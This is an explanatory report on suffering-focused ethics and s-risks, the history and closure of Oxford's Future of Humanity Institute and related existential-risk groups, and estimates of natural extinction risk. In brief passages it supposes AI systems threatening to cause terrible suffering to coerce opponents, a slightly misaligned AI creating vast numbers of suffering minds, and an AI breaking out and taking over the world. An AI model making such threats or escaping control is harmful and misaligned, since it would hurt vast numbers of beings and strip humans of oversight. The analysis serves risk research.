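*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks arise when the efficient way to reach some goal produces suffering as a by-product. The people or machines responsible are indifferent, or would prefer a kinder method but are unwilling to give up efficiency for it. Factory farming follows this pattern, though it is too small to count as an s-risk itself. A future economy might run on artificial workers that learn through something like pain. Researchers or AI systems might also run huge numbers of simulations containing sentient minds, to predict how others will behave or for entertainment.

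Agential s-risks come from someone who wants to cause harm. The motive could be sadism, hatred of another group or revenge. In an escalating conflict, one side might threaten to cause terrible suffering to make the other give in. Both sides could be AI systems. Baumann gives particular attention to leaders with psychopathic or sadistic traits, because advanced technology would multiply the harm that someone like Hitler or Stalin could do.

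Natural s-risks arise without the involvement of a powerful agent. If animals live on many planets and suffer as wild animals do on Earth, the total suffering could be astronomical. Baumann worries least about this type, since there is no evidence of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If humans spread wildlife to other planets, they would create an incidental s-risk rather than a natural one.

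One argument for optimism applies to incidental risks but not to agential risks, in which somebody causes suffering on purpose. Technology tends to make kinder methods cheaper, and most people care at least a little about suffering, so incidental suffering might shrink as societies grow richer. Baumann replies that people have often chosen the cheapest method anyway, as they did with meat.

Because specific forecasts are unreliable, Baumann also looks for conditions that would make many s-risks more likely at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* covers four: advanced technological capabilities, too little effort to prevent suffering, inadequate security and law enforcement, and political polarisation with widely diverging values. Baumann guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, since a society that works well in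 other respects can partly make up for a single failing. For example, even if few people care about suffering, a government that reaches fair compromises might give them enough influence to prevent the worst outcomes. This is a plausible view of how institutions work, but no data support the number.

AI alignment can raise or lower several of these risks. DiGiovanni judged it neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing s-risks. An AI with goals unlike ours might happen to create little suffering, and engineers could protect against particular dangers, such as a tendency to carry out threats, without solving the whole alignment problem. But even if an AI were perfectly obedient, humans could give it values that ignore some minds, such as animals in a simulated wilderness or characters in a sophisticated game.

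A near miss in AI alignment could be worse than complete failure. An AI that tried to create as many happy minds as possible, but had a slightly wrong idea of happiness, might fill space with minds that suffer. An AI with completely unrelated goals would have less reason to create minds, although it might still create them where they were useful. Gloor concludes that, from a suffering-focused point of view, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly good when researchers ignore the worst outcomes, and very good when they design against them.

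### Why these groups reject raising extinction risk

Suffering-focused writers reject hoping for extinction, or even bringing it closer, although a person who values survival at −11 and extinction at zero seems to have a reason to do so. Their reasons include the likelihood of making things worse, the value of cooperation and doubt about their own ethics.

An attempt to raise the risk would probably backfire. Gloor guesses that 80 to 93% of large pandemics and nuclear wars would only delay the settlement of space, because survivors would rebuild, perhaps with harsher values and more hostile politics. If a catastrophe in the example above had a 10% chance of ending humanity, but otherwise raised the chance of the bad future from 1% to 2%, the expected value at the tenfold weight would fall from −11 to 0.9 × −112, or about −101, before counting the suffering in the catastrophe itself. Even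 a rise from 1% to 1.02% would make the catastrophe a net loss.

But Gloor isn't confident that a second civilisation would be worse than this one, and if it were much better, the conclusion would reverse. The argument from cooperation depends less on such forecasts. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive and to avoid astronomical suffering. Baumann therefore thinks s-risk reduction is a good compromise candidate for people with different values, and suggests that suffering-focused altruists might even help others prevent extinction. A few dozen people working against survival would lose potential allies in AI safety, on whom much of their influence depends, and would lead others to work against them.

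Moral uncertainty also favours survival. Someone who is 70% confident in the tenfold weight and 30% confident in equal weights would value survival at 0.7 × −10.9 + 0.3 × 88, or about +19. They would need to be about 89% sure of the tenfold weight before survival looked bad, and few people who know the arguments about population ethics are that sure of their answer. The calculation assumes that the two views measure value on the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

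Some effective altruists take the argument from uncertainty much further. They say that even people who lean towards suffering-focused ethics should prioritise preventing extinction, because wiser descendants could decide later not to settle space. Gloor thinks this gives far too much weight to keeping options open, because most of the danger has already passed if careful and compassionate people control the future, and the worst outcomes come from futures where such people never get to decide.

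Many suffering-focused views also directly forbid killing. As Knutsson and Vinding point out, someone can believe that nothing has positive value and still hold that people have a right to life, or that death harms those who want to live. Only a theory that judges acts purely by the suffering they produce has trouble ruling out killing. Knutsson (2019) writes in *The world destruction argument* that the most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it seems to imply that anyone who could kill everyone painlessly should do so. Knutsson and Vinding reply that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it would justify killing everyone, even painfully, if this made room for enough happier beings. This is a fair reply to a classical utilitarian, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks both theories are wrong to permit murder.

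None of this makes preventing extinction a priority for these groups. Gloor considers work on pandemics and nuclear war unpromising from a purely suffering-focused perspective, and possibly somewhat harmful. AI work is different because a hostile superintelligence would probably settle space itself instead of leaving it empty.

### What most people think about happiness and suffering

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested how ordinary people make these trade-offs in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. When asked what share would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed, they answered 76% on average, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants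 who were asked instead how much of each person's life would have to be happy gave almost the same figure, 75%.

Torture may just be a more intense experience than falling in love, so the next two experiments tried to control for intensity. In one, 356 participants used a scale from −100 to +100. They wanted 72% of people to be happy when both feelings were extreme, and 65% when both were mild. In the other, the researchers told 278 participants that mild happiness and mild suffering were equally intense, and that anyone who had an hour of each would call the experience neutral overall. The average requirement fell to 62% for a population and 60% for a life, or about 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so a large minority weighed the two almost equally, as a classical utilitarian would.

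The researchers then asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people in a neutral state. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change in value, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. The difference between the two scores' distances from 4 was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the procreation asymmetry as a description of common opinion. But with only three steps on either side of the midpoint, the scale could easily be too coarse to detect a difference in the weight people give to happiness and suffering.

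Other questions have produced much stronger asymmetries. In a pilot for the same project, 172 participants considered a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant wanted 1,000 happy people before pressing it, or 100 for each suffering person. Vinding cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45% would not accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. Caviola and colleagues also found that people sometimes prefer adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raises average welfare. This suggests that quick answers are a poor guide to considered views.

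MacAskill has cited the symmetrical result about adding people. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that his summary fits only the answers to one specific question. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* goes further, claiming that average opinion supports a focus on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. The main experiments give limited support for this claim. With a weight of three on suffering, the highest average in the first experiment, survival in the worked example is still worth +66, but at the pilot's ratio of 100 to 1 it is worth −1,000. People's answers seem to depend on whether they are asked to judge a world or create one.

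### Torture and pinpricks

Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, accepts that many familiar objections to negative utilitarianism work equally well against classical utilitarianism, and looks for one that doesn't. The example compares a world where everybody has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick with one where one person is in torment for a century and everybody else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian must choose the torture whenever the population is larger than a trillion. Yet the blissful world contains less torture, is more equal and is the one everyone would choose to live in.

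Vinding answers that lexical views avoid this result because they hold that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. He also offers a parallel case with two possible outcomes. In the first, everybody has a neutral century followed by one tiny pain. In the second, one person endures a century of torture while everyone else has equal amounts of tiny pains and tiny pleasures, followed by two more tiny pleasures. With enough people, classical utilitarianism implies that the second outcome is better. Gustafsson replies that the cases are not alike, because if the pleasures are as intense as the pains, most people would prefer the life of mixed pains and pleasures to the neutral one. Vinding objects that this assumes a tiny pleasure can outweigh a tiny pain, which is the point in dispute.

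Gustafsson's example is more damaging because hardly anybody would give up a century of bliss to avoid a pinprick, while people's preferences in Vinding's case are less obvious. But in both cases, the theory being criticised implies that enough trivial effects can justify a century of torture. A reader who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject both theories.

Gustafsson has a separate example for lexical views with a sharp threshold. In one outcome, everybody has a century of bliss, after which one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everybody spends a century in pain just below that level. On the lexical view, the second outcome is better. Vinding thinks one can accept this if the threshold separates real pain from mere discomfort, or avoid it by denying that the threshold is sharp. The second reply runs into a problem with a series of pains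 from torture down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the last. If enough of the milder pain is always worse than one instance of the pain before it, enough pinpricks are worse than torture. Anyone who holds a lexical view has to deny that condition at some step, even if nobody can say which. People who refuse gambles on tiny chances of enormous value face a similar series, and find it just as hard to say where to stop.

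### The empty world

Richard Yetter Chappell argues that any adequate moral theory must rank a utopia above an empty void, and urges philosophers not to "valorize" the void. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that most suffering-focused views meet this requirement. Lexical and weighted views can count happiness as good, and so prefer a utopia as long as it is free of extreme suffering. Others hold that we have stronger duties to relieve suffering than to create happiness, which leaves open whether happiness is valuable.

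Chappell's objection is really aimed at minimalist views. The Center replies that minimalists value the absence of suffering, not emptiness for its own sake, and that they would consider a joyful world with no suffering just as good as an empty one. This corrects Chappell's wording but concedes that minimalists don't rank the joyful world higher, which is Chappell's main complaint. A minimalist can only deny the intuition that the joyful world is better or argue that the alternative views are worse. The Center does the latter, pointing out that total utilitarianism would favor turning a void into a torture chamber if doing so also created enough people with lives barely worth living.

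Chappell's case against the procreation asymmetry comes down to a similar disagreement. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell’s “Rethinking the Asymmetry”*, its core premise is that it is good in itself for "awesome lives" to come into existence. Someone who accepts the asymmetry already rejects that premise.

### Pain, pleasure and evolution

Another objection is that evolution may have biased the intuitions behind suffering-focused ethics. An animal that suffers a fatal injury loses all its future offspring, while a single mating produces only a few. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains much stronger than our best pleasures. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that engineered minds need not share this imbalance, and that by default we should expect the most pleasure obtainable from a unit of energy to equal the most pain. If so, people who find it obvious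 that torture outweighs any joy are generalising from a biased sample.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding questions whether pleasure is a true opposite of suffering, and notes that some people see an asymmetry even when they compare intense pleasures with milder pains. Evolution could also have biased us the other way. Metzinger thinks that humans have an "existence bias", a drive to go on living at almost any price, which would make us too ready to believe that happiness compensates for suffering. And if future minds have to compete, intense suffering may remain a useful motivator.

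The objection weakens any argument that starts from how bad the worst pains feel. Caviola and colleagues' results partly fit it, since the asymmetry shrank but didn't disappear when participants accepted that the happiness and suffering were equally intense. The objection has less force against someone who thinks a missing pleasure isn't a problem for anybody, because that belief doesn't depend on how intense the pleasure would have been. Shulman's point still matters to that person's forecasts, because minds capable of much greater pleasure would lower the expected ratio of suffering to happiness, though not the moral weight of either.

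### How likely the worst futures are

80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. This is a serious challenge to prioritising the worst futures, but the guess depends on how much weight suffering gets. A future with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering is worth +80 if the two count equally and −100 if suffering counts ten times as much, so people who give suffering more weight will count many more futures as worse than extinction.

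A less likely outcome can also have a higher priority. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and the bad future from the worked example only 0.1%. At equal weights, the expected loss is about 10 units from extinction and 1 from the bad future. At the tenfold weight, it is 9 from extinction and 10 from the bad future. An extra researcher on s-risks could be more valuable still because few people work on them.

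Baumann thinks the probability of s-risks isn't negligible mainly because they could come about in many unrelated ways, including some that nobody has thought of. Each may be unlikely even though the chance of at least one happening is not negligible. Optimists reply that people will try to bring about good futures, whereas a terrible one requires things to go wrong in very specific ways. Baumann's argument is a good reason not to dismiss all s-risks because one scenario sounds far-fetched, but it doesn't show how probable they are. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give almost a 10% chance of disaster, while ten with a one-in-a-million chance each would give only about one in 100,000.

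## How the existential-risk institutes grew and why some closed

Nick Bostrom published the argument about astronomical waste in 2003, as a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford University. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Their group was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Bostrom could pursue questions like astronomical waste. FHI lasted nineteen years and grew to about 40 people. A large part of its biggest grant was still unspent when it closed.

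### Human enhancement and the need for grants

FHI began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. One was the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who stayed until the end and wrote the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He presents it as a kind of oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

The institute's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, which had little to do with extinction. The institute took part from 2006 to 2008 and worked on ways of improving people's mental abilities. The subject suited Bostrom and Sandberg, who had both belonged to an online community of transhumanists, people who hope to extend human lifespans and abilities through technology. The project was also a way to pay salaries. According to Sandberg, the team produced the "deliverables" that the grant required and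 spent the rest of its time on the questions it cared about most.

Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the institute's own aims. He quotes a comment on the forum LessWrong by an FHI member, who explained that without enough money from private philanthropists, "we have to chase academic funding pots". The commenter worried that potential donors would then see the less relevant papers as a reason not to give. Dependence on academia also affected hiring. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so FHI needed candidates whose work made sense to them.

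The same thing happened with the reinsurance company Amlin, which paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. Insurers relied on the same few catastrophe models, and Amlin wanted to know whether an error in them could make many insurers fail at once. The researchers produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg considers the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to another Oxford institute.

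Even when money was short, the researchers found time for their own priorities. In 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risk, and Bostrom co-edited a book on the subject. Sandberg credits the conference and the book with bringing together a field that barely existed.

### How FHI chose its topics

In an April 2006 newsletter, Bostrom called the research agenda "opportunistic". The institute would work on whatever questions it could analyse and on which new insights would most help humanity navigate its future. Ten years later, its website listed three criteria for choosing a question: it had to be critically important for humanity's future, it had to be unduly neglected, and the researchers needed some idea of how to answer it.

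FHI's researchers usually began with an exploratory study to find out whether anyone could say anything rigorous about a topic. If they got a result, they published it, held workshops, listed further questions and tried to attract able people from other disciplines. Once enough others were working on the topic, FHI would look for the next one, because it aimed to work where an extra researcher made the most difference.

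Human enhancement was the first large topic that FHI dropped. It still interested academics and the public in 2010, but by then FHI's researchers had come to think that it would matter much less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence.

The turn to AI safety was partly accidental. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing because controlling a machine more intelligent than people was a much deeper problem than he had expected. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Partly because many AI engineers doubted that there was any real science in the subject, FHI's staff began to publish at the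 engineers' conferences.

Even if somebody found a technical way to make AI safe, companies and governments might not use it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up an AI governance programme to work on this problem, and it grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 the team left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

Sandberg says the team moved to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy, the part of the university that housed FHI. So although the move fit the intended method, in which a mature topic leaves for a home of its own, its timing is weak evidence of whether the topic was ready.

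FHI also tried many people and kept few. Because dismissing anyone at Oxford was almost impossible, it gave researchers contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg thinks this let the institute take chances on unusual candidates. When it found that most applicants were too narrow, it started a Research Scholars Programme in 2018, which gave young researchers two years to explore. It also paid for doctoral students from nearly every division of the university.

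It is harder to say how much credit FHI deserves for the fields it helped to start. Sandberg acknowledges that outside associates did much of the work. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed many former staff for a book chapter. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), he concludes that the world would have invented AI governance without FHI, but would have noticed the dangers later and had fewer trained people to work on them. That seems a fair guess, though nobody can test it.

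### From small grants to a very large one

Sandberg's figures show how suddenly the institute became rich.

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through what is now the Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
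| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, to FHI researchers | $1.8 million |
| Mid-2010s | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The first four rows total about £4.2 million over a decade. The 2018 grant was more than three times that amount, and was then the largest in the history of the philosophy faculty. Most of the earlier money was restricted to particular subjects. The European grant, for example, funded research on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, shared FHI's aims and let it choose its own work.

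Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors. New teams worked on biological risks and population ethics. In early 2020 the biological risk team warned colleagues to prepare for working from home, and other staff set up an epidemic forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day.

FHI left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent. The faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring at all.

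### The freeze and the closure

Relations with the faculty had been getting worse for years. One of FHI's administrators invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse still when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018.

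In 2020 the faculty froze fundraising and hiring. It occasionally lifted the hiring freeze after negotiation, but researchers whose contracts ran out were hard to replace. The delays also hurt work in progress. Jan Kulveit, who had led the epidemic forecasting, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn governments about a second wave. The expansion never happened, although a philanthropist offered to fund it. The university found the money too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have hired software engineers from outside.

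FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant, but estimated that it set back the institute's dealings with the administration by about a year. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

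To resolve the situation, senior staff considered moving the institute to one of Oxford's colleges or to the physics faculty, leaving the university, or hiring a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed research. None of this happened. Staff valued the connection with Oxford too much to leave readily, and they suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of FHI's impending closure from a university IT worker who had come to take back his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

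### Competing explanations

On its website, the Future of Humanity Institute attributes its closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy" in a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted, and spoke of pressure to conform at an institute where most researchers were no longer philosophers.

Oxford has said very little about the closure. Its spokesperson told the newspaper that the university regularly considers the best structures for research and, after considering them, had decided to close FHI. In another statement, in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither statement gave a reason. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university repeated the first statement and the faculty chair declined to comment.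 Almost everything known about the quarrel therefore comes from people who worked at FHI or sympathised with it.

Even their evidence puts some of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email and travelling without risk assessments. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI also bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bills. Sandberg admits that the institute invested too little in university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one.

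Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. This is believable, because the institute had outgrown the faculty that housed it, and a department used to replacing philosophy teachers had to administer fast-changing projects in biology, computing and public policy. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, pointed to a disagreement about what counted as good work, with the faculty valuing papers in prestigious journals and FHI valuing "cool ideas that could improve the world". But limited capacity doesn't explain why Oxford couldn't find the institute another home, or use some of its unspent money to pay for more administrators.

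A scandal involving Bostrom made a rescue harder. In January 2023 he published an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic, Émile Torres, was likely to release it. In it, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear that claim. He apologised and repudiated the email, but left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying this was outside his expertise. Some of his staff found the apology insensitive. The university suspended him and barred him from contacting colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

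According to Bostrom, Oxford said the email had nothing to do with the closure, and the university has not contradicted him. The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. But it may have driven away allies when FHI needed them, a few months after the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major donor to effective altruism, had embarrassed the movement.

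Torres's broader complaint is that longtermism is a "noxious ideology" and amounts to "eugenics on steroids", and Torres took the email as evidence for this. One philosopher's old email is weak evidence about the motives of a whole school of thought, though it was reasonable to ask what Bostrom still believed.

Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, thinks that much of the institute's research was of low quality and perhaps harmful, because it divided existential risk into separate topics such as AI and pandemics instead of studying the institutions and incentives that produce all of these risks. Ough's example is factory farming, which makes pandemics more likely while the farms bear little of the cost. FHI usually answered that studying these underlying causes was worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially at a small institute. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic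 Risk Institute was less critical, telling Ough that FHI's picture of a single AI system breaking out and taking over the world looked dated, but that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed up their fame with significant research.

There is no sign that Oxford closed FHI because of criticisms like these. Within four months, the university announced a new laboratory in the same faculty, with entirely different staff, for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, so the faculty evidently did not object to research on large questions about the future of AI.

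### The Global Priorities Institute and the two Forethoughts

In 2024 Ough described the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which had survived in the same faculty, as "less zany" and "more academically legible" than FHI. GPI had also closed by the end of July 2025.

The two institutes had started very differently. GPI had a large philanthropic grant from the outset. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* records a February 2018 award of about £2.4 million over five years. By the end of that year, the institute had hired its first postdoctoral researchers and chosen longtermism as its initial focus. It also aimed for ordinary academic success. Greaves's *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2020* (2020) counted papers accepted by journals and listed getting existing drafts published among the year's main goals. Four incoming postdoctoral researchers would nearly double the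 research team, which implies a total of eight or nine. Two of the four were economists, GPI's first postdoctoral researchers in that discipline.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher and GPI's founding director, handed over to Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto (*Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*). Over its seven years the institute held 20 academic workshops and trained young economists who went on to universities such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago.

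The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) depended heavily on one funder. In the 2019–20 academic year, £2.5 million of the £3.1 million it raised came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended another £2.1 million in February 2023, and two later grants totalled £2.4 million, so the foundation was still funding GPI well after FHI's freeze began. GPI gives no reason for closing on its website, so it is impossible to tell whether money, staffing or the university was decisive, or whether the faculty treated GPI as it had treated FHI. But the closure does show that conventional journal papers and generous grants were not enough to keep such an institute open.

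The old Forethought Foundation worked closely with GPI but, according to the EA Forum, belonged to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The newer Forethought is also in Oxford, outside the university. By 2025 its staff included MacAskill and two people from FHI, Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse.

Forethought said in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it had enough money to maintain its budget until mid-December 2026. It asked for another $3.9 million to expand its work on preventing AI-enabled coups and to start work on new subjects, including rights for digital minds and the governance of space. It feared having to turn away good researchers for lack of money.

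### Cambridge, and a small institute in America

FHI also helped to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, its closest counterpart at another university. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, did much to set up the centre in 2012 and became its founding executive director. The centre still operates within a larger Cambridge institute, so this kind of research can last at a university.

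The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, founded in America a year earlier, has instead stayed independent of universities. It has therefore been free of university hiring restrictions, but it has remained tiny.

### From mathematics to public warnings

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of these groups and has changed the most. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, it was still called the Singularity Institute when it began running an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. It ran the conference at first with Stanford University and money from the investor Peter Thiel. It sold the conference and its name to another organisation in December 2012 and took its present name the next month.

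MIRI then concentrated on technical research, describing itself as a nonprofit for research in mathematics and computer science, with a budget that went mostly to researchers' salaries (MIRI, 2018). Its team was largest in 2020, when it spent $7.7 million. By 2022 its spending had fallen to $5.4 million, and around that time it stopped focusing mainly on technical research.

MIRI's turn to advocacy centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI (2025) reported that about seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, worked full time on communications, while a separate team drafted an international agreement to halt the race towards superintelligence. The institute continued only a small amount of technical alignment research. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3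 million on research, now mostly on governance. In 2026 it also launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

A change this large could have driven away MIRI's old supporters. The institute had not held a fundraiser since 2019 and didn't know how many of them would pay for campaigning. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, more than a third of it from people who had never given before, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. The total was a record for the institute but well short of its $6 million target.

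Then Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI had expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve. These gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled that, to more than three years of planned spending. The small donors showed that the new strategy had supporters, but Moskovitz's gift was nearly three times as large as the whole fundraiser.

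### The Future of Life Institute and its single donor

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was incorporated in 2014. Its first round of grants supported FHI's researchers in 2015, and it organised two influential AI conferences, in Puerto Rico that year and at Asilomar in California in 2017.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since become far richer than the research institutes. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show contributions of $45.2 million and spending of $46.2 million. FLI spent $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than the $5.0 million it paid its own staff. Even without the grants, its spending was nearly three times MIRI's.

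The Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director, supplied 99% of FLI's revenue that year, or $45.2 million according to the accounts. FLI ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks at its 2025 rate of spending. If the money stopped, FLI could cut its grants quickly, but it would still need a new source of funding within months.

### What universities offered and what they cost

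The independent groups could change direction much faster than those at Oxford. MIRI went from mathematics to public campaigning in a few years, which would have been very hard inside a philosophy faculty. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, and Sandberg thinks that rules favouring conventional academic careers also kept out candidates from under-represented groups. FHI had to follow university pay scales even when a donor would have paid more. After it moved into a building with several charities in 2021, university regulations barred its staff from using the nap room.

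In return, Oxford lent its respectability to a handful of people with strange ideas. Doctoral students could join them without giving up an academic career, and the university's name probably helped when they spoke to parliaments and the United Nations. For the first few years, while FHI was small enough for the faculty to ignore, Bostrom largely managed to shield his researchers from teaching, committees and pressure to publish.

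MIRI and Forethought plan around how many months of funds they have left, while FHI had funds it couldn't use. The Oxford institutes still depended on a donor, despite being part of a university. FHI had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, and most of GPI's known income also came from Open Philanthropy. Both institutes therefore needed the continued goodwill of a foundation and a faculty.

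These are too few cases to show that independence is safer. Cambridge's centre has outlasted both Oxford institutes, and the Forethought Foundation closed even though it didn't belong to a university. The clearest comparison is between FHI and its own governance team, which faced the same restrictions, left in 2021 and succeeded as an independent centre. FHI stayed for another three years, and Bostrom has since told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

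## What existential-risk groups study

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote many of the field's best-known papers on how to estimate the risk of events that have never happened, including human extinction. They had no past cases to count, so they had to use indirect evidence, such as how long humans have survived.

### How often nature might kill everyone

A species that faced a high risk of extinction every year would be very unlikely to last 200,000 years, as humans have. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this reasoning to set an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that scientists haven't discovered.

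Their model assumes a constant annual risk of extinction, *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a risk of one in 10,000 a year, a species has about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years. The researchers compared possible rates with a baseline so low that survival is almost certain. Humanity's survival so far would be a tenth as likely as at that baseline if the risk were one in 87,000 a year, and a millionth as likely if it were one in 14,000. The limits on the annual risk are lower if humanity is assumed to have begun earlier.

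| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk that makes survival a tenth as likely | Annual risk that makes survival a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils from Morocco, possibly more primitive | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

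An annual risk of one in 870,000 is about one in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for all natural risks.

The ratios in the table are not probabilities that the true risk is lower, so someone with strong independent reasons could still believe the risk is high. But other evidence fits the limits. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions seem harder to reconcile with the limits, because by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years. But most probably don't threaten extinction, since people in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years.

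None of this puts an upper limit on the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, which early humans never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was over four times their most cautious upper limit for the yearly risk from all natural causes.

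### The anthropic shadow

The record of past catastrophes might be misleading because only survivors can study it. For example, nobody will ever find the crater of an asteroid that wiped out their own ancestors. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this hidden part of history the anthropic shadow and argued that it leads scientists to underestimate the most destructive hazards.

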